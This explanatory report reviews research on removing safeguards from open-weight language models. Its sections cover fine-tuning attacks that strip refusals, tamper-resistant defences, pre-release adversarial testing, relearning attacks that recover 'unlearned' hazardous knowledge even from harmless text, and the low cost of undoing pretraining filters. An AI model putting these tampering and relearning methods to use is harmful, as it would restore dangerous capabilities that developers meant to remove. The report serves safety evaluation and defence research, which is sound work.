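Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a harmful request between 0 and 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A convincing answer can still be wrong, so a high score is better evidence that the safeguard failed than that the model could help someone cause harm.

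Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the tampering method that worked best on it. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Average scores for the six malicious forms of fine-tuning ranged only from 0.76 to 0.84. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless tampering and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Some models had weak safeguards even before tampering, and one Mistral model already scored 0.64.

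The leading open-weight models are now far larger than those in the main experiment. Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary test on two larger models and found no sign that larger models resist tampering better. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after tampering, compared with 0.83 for the Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored about the same as a smaller Qwen model.

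The least consistent results came from comparing base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that were then trained, as is usual, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the versions with later training were usually less harmful after tampering. At 4 billion weights, for example, their harmfulness score averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the versions with later training were usually more harmful, especially at the smallest size. Both kinds of Llama model refused about equally often after tampering, but those with later training seemed to write better answers to harmful requests. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary later training makes a model harder to tamper with.

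### Defences meant to survive retraining

Some researchers have designed safeguards to be tamper-resistant, meaning harder to undo for someone who can change the model's weights. One approach simulates tampering during safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing after real tampering. Another disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that it can't give a useful answer even if it stops refusing.

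The five defended models in TamperBench mostly did no better than the undefended original. One, whose defence disrupts internal processing, averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the original (lower is better), but malicious tampering raised its score to 0.85, the same as the original's. TAR, a defence that simulates tampering, lowered the worst score by 0.12. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the lost points came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Casper and colleagues describe the same trade-off in other work: safeguards that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency.

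Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. On two of the models, four defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' general knowledge, but those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious tampering. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

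The defences did better against much weaker retraining, which was short and used only a small share of harmful examples. One defence, tuned for this situation, reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength retraining, every model still scored 0.82 or above with either of the two defences tuned this way. Such defences might therefore help when a customer weakens a model by accident, but they offer little protection against someone determined to weaken it.

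TamperBench did not measure hazardous knowledge directly, but detailed answers returned so readily that the defences had probably left most of the knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods applied after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge. The same doubt applies to machine unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge itself.

### Open and closed access

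A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can monitor them and screen their training data. It can also mix its own safety examples into the training or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these last two defences work only where the provider controls the fine-tuning, so they can't protect open weights. Researchers have got harmful training past data screening, but a company can tighten its controls when it learns of a failure. The *International AI Safety Report*, which sums up the expert consensus, likewise says that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove.

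Refusal training is more effective on a closed model, because an outsider who can't change the weights has to find a wording that gets past both the refusals and the company's filters. The capability is still there, but it is harder to reach as long as the company keeps control of the weights.

On an open-weight model, refusals still deter casual misuse. Many people use a model unmodified, and someone who asks for dangerous help on impulse will usually get a refusal and may give up. This protection weakens once people share altered copies, because only the first person to disable a model's safeguards has to do the fine-tuning, and everyone after that can download the result. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

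### Testing for tampering before release

Developers usually report how often the released version of a model refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how the model will behave after retraining. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for instance, gives the US company's open-weight model Inkling a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, where a higher score appears to mean a safer model. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, score 98.7% and 98.5%. The three look about equally safe on this measure, although anyone with enough computing power can retrain Inkling.

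Casper and colleagues checked what developers had published about ten of the most downloaded open-weight models or model families of 2025, one from each organisation. As of mid-October that year, gpt-oss was the only one with published results from adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers retrain a model as an attacker might. To their knowledge, it was also the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

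OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the test: whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyberattacks, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

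Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. The retrained model almost never refused and kept its general ability. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and worse in cybersecurity.

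OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. The company also found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities and overstated the risk gpt-oss added.

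The case for releasing gpt-oss thus depended on the model's limited capabilities. Its refusals hardly mattered, because the testers had assumed that an attacker would remove them and had shown that this was possible. The same argument could not justify releasing a model that reached the threshold. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models as High in biology when it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

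Thinking Machines Lab has since reported similar tests. Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, the company tested versions with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also describes a fine-tuning study of the worst that Inkling and a smaller related model could do. The company concluded that neither was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. As with gpt-oss, the argument depended on the models being less capable than the best available.

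Meta's October announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be open, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement mentions no tests of retrained versions, though it refers readers to the model card for detailed results. It also encourages developers to fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

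Thinking Machines Lab has started to delay releasing weights until testing is complete. According to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it launched a more capable model on 5 November 2026 only through its own service. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished. Until then, it could still change or withdraw the model.

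## Does machine unlearning erase knowledge or hide it?

Most machine unlearning methods hide knowledge rather than erase it. After unlearning, a model can score no better than guessing on a subject and still regain almost all of its earlier accuracy when someone retrains it on other material, sometimes ordinary web pages. A few methods do better. One rebuilds much of the network, which takes more than half the compute needed to train a new one. Several from 2026 change far less of the model and still resist retraining much better than older methods.

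### Three ways to make a model forget

An unlearning method usually starts from two collections of text. The forget set represents the forget domain, the subject the developer wants the model to lose, and the retain set represents the retain domain, everything the model should keep. Like ordinary training, unlearning adjusts the weights to lower a loss, but this loss rewards failure on the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compares three such methods, which represent the main families.

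Gradient difference trains the model backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and both terms on the right measure how badly the model predicts text. Because of the minus sign, the total falls as predictions on the forget set get worse. The retain term raises the total if the damage spreads to other subjects. The two terms are hard to balance because predictions on the forget set can get worse without limit. Ren and colleagues report that backwards training can badly damage a model's general abilities. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), slows the decline.

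Maximum entropy pushes the model towards uniform guessing:

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

L_uniform measures how far the model's predictions on forget text are from giving every next word equal probability. Equal probabilities represent ignorance better than a wrong answer does, because a model that avoids the right answer more often than chance still has information about which answer is right.

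Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network, on its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text:

L(θ) = L_misdirect(θ) + L_preserve(θ)

L_misdirect is the squared distance, at chosen layers, between the model's activations on forget text and a fixed random direction. Lowering it scrambles what the later layers receive when the text is about the forget domain. L_preserve is the squared distance between the model's activations on retain text and those of the original model. Keeping it small lets the model process other subjects much as before.

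Ren and colleagues classify backwards training as a method that aims to remove knowledge and RMU as one that aims only to suppress it. This distinction made little difference to the results of the retraining experiments below.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and the test researchers still use to judge most such methods. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that borders on the most dangerous material or leads up to it. The team removed sensitive and export-controlled information, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Researchers usually also report scores on MMLU,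 a general-knowledge test. Ideally, unlearning lowers the WMDP score to 25% and leaves the MMLU score unchanged.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help such a user, since it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. Later work has mostly challenged the claim about low scores. A model can score low because its knowledge is hidden rather than erased. It can also score low because its general abilities are damaged, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that low WMDP accuracy alone does not show that a model has forgotten selectively.

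Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by trying to read it from the activations with simple classifiers and to extract it with adversarial prompts. Both attempts failed, but neither involved retraining the model. The team was thinking largely of closed models, where the company could apply unlearning just before serving the model to the public and keep the original for approved researchers.

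### Deeb and Roger's test

One way to look for hidden knowledge is to retrain the model on the forget set and see how fast its score rises. But this retraining shows the model the same facts it is then tested on, so if the score rises, the model may have recovered the facts or simply learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish the two.

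They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had truly removed that fact, the weights would come out the same, apart from random variation, as they would have in a world where the right answer was 1949. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer to the question, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For a network with billions of weights this is impractical to calculate, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

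1. Collect facts that do not reveal one another, and split them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Apply unlearning to both groups.
3. Retrain the model on T alone.
4. Examine it on V.

Suppose T includes the founding date of the World Health Organization and V includes the year of an unrelated earthquake. Nobody can work out the earthquake's year from the WHO's founding date, so retraining on T would not help a model that had never learned that year. If the retrained model gives the right year, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning. The method works because unlearning suppressed T and V together, so retraining that lifts the suppression from T tends to lift it from V as well.

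Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with randomly generated birth years for people with invented names. They took a model that had never seen these birth years, trained it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, not much above guessing.

The main experiment used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The MMLU subjects were grouped so that learning one group would help little with another. The experiment tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, using versions whose accuracy on the retain questions had dropped by no more than 5%. Unlearning used plain prose, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just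 one way of writing it.

Every method failed on all of these sets. The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on V that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing alone would recover part of that accuracy. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a model that only guessed would get 25%, which is 38% of 65%. But 88% is still much closer to full recovery than to guessing.

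In one test, the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, which made the model close to useless. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates, so the recovery was not just a result of weak unlearning.

The one exception was the set of invented birthdays. Llama 3 did not know these, so Deeb and Roger added them by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. Some popular benchmarks also test the removal of knowledge added by fine-tuning. In TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on facts about 200 fictitious authors and then try to remove some of them. A method can look much more robust on such a test than it would on knowledge from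 pretraining.

The test can detect hidden knowledge but can't prove that knowledge is gone. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might leave V suppressed. Deeb and Roger tested a case of this kind with a model they built to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% after unlearning to 83%, so the test detected the hidden knowledge there too, though they are unsure how far this result applies to less artificial cases.

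A bigger limitation is that the test works only on separate facts. Someone who practises half of a skill gets better at the other half, so the ability to write code can't be split cleanly into T and V. Deeb and Roger had to leave skill-based questions out of WMDP for this reason. Much of what makes a model dangerous, especially in computer hacking, is probably skill of this sort.

### Recovery from harmless text

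In Deeb and Roger's experiment, whoever retrains the model already has some of the forgotten facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used none of those facts. They took models that had unlearned the WMDP subjects and retrained them on a general collection of web pages. A Llama 3 model scored 71% on the biosecurity questions before unlearning, 11% after RMU, and 72% after retraining. A second model, Zephyr, went from 66% to 15% and back to 66%. The results were similar for the cybersecurity questions and for an unlearning method based on backwards training.

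A model that had lost only the knowledge would guess and score about 25%. These models scored lower because they often failed to give a usable answer. Doshi and Stickland conclude that unlearning had taught the models to filter out certain questions but had left the information in place.

Rewording or translating the questions also raised some scores. The largest increase was 1,750%, but that was a rise from 1% to 17.8%, still below what guessing would score. The retraining results are much stronger evidence.

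Retraining a model on harmless text can bring back forgotten knowledge, and the text's topic matters less than researchers used to think. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that texts closer to the forgotten subject restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a study from February 2026, found that BLUR's text collections differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When the study reran the comparison with an equal number of training steps, most of the advantage of closer texts disappeared. In a test on the Harry Potter novels, meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about the characters.

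The researchers then separated the effects of topic and sentence structure. They made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors from the TOFU dataset and tested whether it could still give their full names. They retrained some copies on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and other copies on the same question, "What is the full name of the author born in …?", asked about different authors. After 50 steps of backwards training, retraining on the same question brought names back within a few steps, while retraining on other questions about the same authors brought none back, however long it went on.

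This happened because unlearning had mainly made the model unable to begin its answers. Every answer consisted of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. The researchers found that unlearning raised the loss far more on the words of the stock phrase than on the name. Once retraining restored the phrase, the model produced the name as well.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. When the researchers did this, the model suppressed the phrase and the name about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps no names came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. However, the main experiment used facts added by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looks more effective than it is on such facts.

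The finding is a problem for companies that screen customers' fine-tuning data for dangerous topics, because text that shares only its sentence structure with the forgotten material would look harmless.

To look for hidden knowledge inside the network, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how much each neuron (here a single number among the activations) raised or lowered the probability of an answer the model had been trained to forget. If unlearning erased knowledge, the neurons that had raised that probability should raise it less. In most of the models they tested, those neurons changed comparatively little. The model stopped giving the answer because other neurons had begun to lower its probability by a larger amount. Later training that disturbs these other neurons can make the model give the answer again.

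Yang and colleagues designed a method, SSIUU, that penalises any growth in this opposition, so that the model can lower the probability only by weakening the original support. They tested it on facts about celebrities that a small Llama model learned in pretraining. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, accuracy on the rest rose from zero to between 18% and 68% with six existing methods, and to 15% with SSIUU. The advantage was smaller when the retraining used harmless instructions, with accuracy rising to 13% with SSIUU and 14% with the best existing method.

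### Same outputs, different recovery

All of these methods are imperfect, so better unlearning might close the gap. Lee and colleagues tested the best case for unlearning, as judged by a model's outputs. They built a model called the oracle, which never saw the unwanted material, so that they could train another model to copy its outputs.

They pretrained a small network, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the forget domain. The oracle had the same design but had seen only the English. They then trained the bilingual network to reproduce the oracle's predictions on both English and Korean text, until the difference between the two networks' predictions was close to zero. As a comparison, they trained a network with fresh random weights to reproduce the same predictions. All three networks then behaved almost identically, and none could handle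 Korean.

Finally, the researchers retrained all three networks on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment) and compared each network's fastest recovery. The network that had previously been trained on Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The results were the same for arithmetic, with addition and subtraction as the skills to keep and multiplication and division as the skills to remove.

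A network's behaviour does not determine its latent capacity. No examiner could have told the three networks apart by questioning them, yet one could relearn Korean with much less training than the others. This is probably because training changes a network no more than necessary. The bilingual network could match the oracle by blocking its Korean before it reached the output, without losing the underlying ability. The fresh network had no Korean ability to begin with and could not learn any from the oracle's predictions.

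The result also undermines the usual definition of successful unlearning, which compares only outputs. The bilingual network met that standard about as well as any network could, but still kept much of what it needed to relearn Korean.

### UNDO and its price

Distillation, which companies already use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models, trains one network to copy another's outputs. Lee and colleagues realised that it could also strengthen ordinary unlearning, since a fresh network copies the old one's behaviour without its unused capabilities. In practice no oracle exists, so they applied gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU to the original model and distilled the result into a network with random weights.

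The new networks relearned the forget domain much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The outcome depended on the model they copied. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where it had left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy.

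The drawback is that this amounts to training a model from scratch. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a compromise that damages the old network instead of discarding it. After ordinary unlearning, it changes every weight as follows:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ_suppressed is the weights after unlearning, N is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network, and β sets how strong the random part is. The important number is α, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0 nothing changes. At 0.6, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and the method adds some noise. At 1 the old weights are gone. UNDO then repairs the damaged network by distillation, using the undamaged version as the teacher, until it has at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or has gone through the pretraining data once.

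More damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. With languages, the two increased roughly together. In arithmetic, small amounts of damage did little to slow relearning, and the benefit became clear only when α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a developer who filters has to sort all of it.

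Those figures come from small networks and simple tasks. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning in both biosecurity and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 5%, and some competing methods offered a similar balance of resistance and general ability. The researchers blame too little repair, since they distilled on 0.015% as much text as Google used to pretrain the model. They expect a large developer could do better, but nobody has shown this at that scale.

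If the same proportions held for a leading model, UNDO would need more than half as much computing as training the model again. A company might accept that if it already planned to distil the model, but it would be unlikely to do so each time someone found more knowledge to remove.

### Cheaper methods from 2026

About a year after that work, two teams argued that a developer can make unlearning last without rebuilding the network if the changes are made in the right place. Both start from the fact that a network's activations vary much more in some directions, or patterns of change across many activations, than in others. The directions with the most variation reflect what many texts share, such as frequent English words and a field's general vocabulary, while those with little variation reflect more specific content.

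Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that existing methods make most of their changes in the high-variation directions, which are also the ones that retraining restores most easily. From a simplified mathematical model of training they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

σₖ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. By this formula, a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. Xiao and colleagues therefore take the high-variation directions out of the unlearning loss, which forces the changes into the rest. They call this minor component unlearning, or MCU.

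They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Their results also include MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR, which filters shared directions out of each update. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 25%.

| WMDP subject | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
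|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU + MCU | 57.6 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| Biosecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Biosecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

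The best combination left the model close to guessing even after retraining, with little loss of general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to about 64.6%, whereas RMU alone had cut it to 52.8% in the cybersecurity test. Adding MCU to plain RMU hardly changed the outcome, and MLP Breaking and CIR produced most of the improvement without it.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in *RepSelect*. They simulated someone retraining a model on the forget domain and measured where the changes fell. Within the part of the network's activity that they analysed, 34% of the changes from retraining fell in the 50 directions with the most variation. Older unlearning methods put between 33% and 41% of their changes in those same directions, compared with about 6% for RepSelect.

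RepSelect was tested on three models and five kinds of content, including hazardous knowledge, facts about real people and a tendency to flatter users. After retraining, the reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five older methods. On the biosecurity questions, the Llama model gave the right answer a probability of 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after retraining. Someone who knew how RepSelect worked and targeted its changes in retraining did no better than someone who used ordinary fine-tuning. A run took 5 to 20 minutes.

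The multiple of 4 to 40 combines two advantages: removing more hazardous knowledge for a given amount of damage to the model, and keeping it removed after retraining. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had disturbed the model's other predictions by a small fixed amount. Within that limit, NPO and RMU barely reduced the hazardous knowledge, so retraining had little to reverse.

RepSelect also worked less well on tendencies than on facts. For responses that encouraged animal abuse, it cut the probability per token (a word or piece of a word) by only 13% in relative terms. The researchers point out that this reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer would have about 0.1% of its original probability. But that figure applies to one exact answer, and a model can express the same harmful advice in many ways. The calculation doesn't show how likely the model is to give that advice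 in some form.

Other recent methods have had mixed results under retraining:

- *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a protective step to NPO. After retraining on a small sample of the forget set, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the extra step, so some of the knowledge still came back.
- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage after RMU that reduced recovery from both harmful and harmless retraining, while making it easier for the model to learn an unrelated new task. That combination matters because most people who fine-tune an open-weight model have legitimate reasons.
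- *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and general ability in one TOFU test, well ahead of the next method at 0.83. Its developers report that it nonetheless suffers when someone retrains the model on the forget set.

Sondej and colleagues attribute to Lee and colleagues the doubt that anyone can make unlearning robust after pretraining, and they take their own results as evidence against it. They may be right for separate facts, where the new methods have done best. But their test, like Deeb and Roger's, measures whether the model still holds facts that the retraining did not supply. Someone who has the missing documents can retrain the model on them, and the test does not measure how long that takes. To judge that time, researchers need to compare it with the time taken by a model that never saw the material. Lee and colleagues could make this comparison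 because their networks were small. Both 2026 teams used models that large companies had pretrained, and no versions of those models exist that never saw the material. Both teams report how much a model recovers after limited retraining, and neither proves a minimum number of steps for returning to the original score.

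## Is a capability that was never learned harder to gain?

A capability that a model never learned is harder to gain than one it has unlearned, but in experiments so far gaining it has not been expensive. When developers leave a subject out of the pretraining data, teaching it to the model afterwards can take ten or more times as much fine-tuning as restoring it after unlearning. With the models researchers have tested, the computing costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

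A model trained on filtered data also provides a baseline that most unlearning research lacks, because the fine-tuning it needs is roughly how much it takes to teach a model the subject from scratch.

### How developers filter a training collection

Developers label the training text, then remove or mask the flagged parts. They train a model on what is left and test it on both the forget domain and the retain domain. To measure the filter's effect, they also need an otherwise identical model trained on all the text.

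*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this for hazardous biology. They had more than 400 million documents, too many to check closely, so they first searched for about 6,000 terms. Over 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A small classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, could then judge the rest. It used less than 1% as much computing as training the language model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the collection.

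The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them on the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on those questions, so the team removed the ones whose answers other models could guess from the options alone. It also used a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

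Before any retraining, filtering did about as well as circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text much as RMU does. Filtering held up better under retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text from the forget domain, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, which had only suppressed the dangerous knowledge, but it didn't give the filtered models facts they had never learned.

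### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. A page about farming may include two sentences on disease, and the developer has to keep or remove the entire page. Keeping it carries a risk because models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some French from phrases quoted on those pages.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens out of the training data. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. A small classifier labelled each token in context, because "virus" may belong to medicine on one page and to computer security on another.

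The filtering used two methods, neither of which rewarded the model for predicting flagged tokens. Masking left the tokens in the text as context, while removal replaced each one with a blank placeholder. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Compared with an unfiltered model, the largest filtered models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

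The paper's most striking number, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is not a recovery cost. It compares the compute used in two pretraining runs:

slowdown = C ÷ C*, where L_unfiltered(C*) = L_filtered(C)

The slowdown from filtering is the compute spent on pretraining the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

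These ratios become very large because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For instance, if each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by a tenth, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss only about 50% higher.

To measure recovery, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, masking 3 times as many and removal 13 times as many. They summarize this as roughly ten times the resistance of unlearning. Recovery was much quicker than the 7,000-fold figure suggests, probably because the fine-tuning text was all about medicine and the model had already learned English and a good deal of biology.

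### The price in dollars

The UK AI Security Institute and other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* in October 2026. In it, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues write that filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing to undo than safeguards added after pretraining. They also estimate that someone could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

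The two statements are compatible. One full fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* took close to 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. Spread over 10,000 steps, that is half a cent per step. Undoing a safeguard that fails after 100 steps costs about 50 cents, and undoing one that lasts 10,000 steps costs about $50. The second safeguard is a hundred times as hard to undo, but almost anyone could afford either.

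Maiwald and colleagues note that their estimate depends on suitable text being available, and that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. They also treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, but that was the length of the longest run in *Deep Ignorance*, not a measured point of full recovery.

*Deep Ignorance* predicts that obtaining text would be a bigger obstacle than computing. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000, so gathering good material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Truly hazardous material could be even harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much effort it would take or how well a cheaper collection would work. If the text cost $50,000, computing would add a thousandth to the total.

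Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments used protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins as other language models learn patterns in text. Biologists use these models in research, and developers usually release their weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at several tasks involving such proteins but hardly changed their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance. Recovery cost more for larger models, but even the most expensive case took only $47 to $79 of computing.

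That figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing data. The researchers consider this exclusion reasonable for protein models but perhaps not for other kinds. They conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They did not release their models, filtered data or fine-tuning code.

### What filtering loses and what it misses

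Any filter strict enough to catch most dangerous text also discards useful text. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier could catch 98% of the text in the forget domain, but only 44% of what it flagged at that setting belonged to that domain.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Overly aggressive filters mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the setting the team chose, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in harmless subjects. The paper calls the drop a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten guessing. The model knew little of the subject to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of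 how the filter would work on a stronger model. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost points.

Accurate labels are hard to get, and a classifier that scores well on test documents can still filter training data poorly. Chen and colleagues tried several classifiers, and a large model following written instructions did best on test documents. When they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real training data.

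Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labeling errors by flipping some of their own labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging more text, but every model Rathi and Radford trained this way also lost some general ability. Larger models lost less, since they could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text.

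Even a perfect filter can't stop someone from giving the model the missing information when they use it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking often failed to. The two defences therefore complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the supplied passages. This weakness matters most for models that can search the web, although *Deep Ignorance* notes that anyone with such a search tool could find the documents without the model, which limits how much help the model adds.

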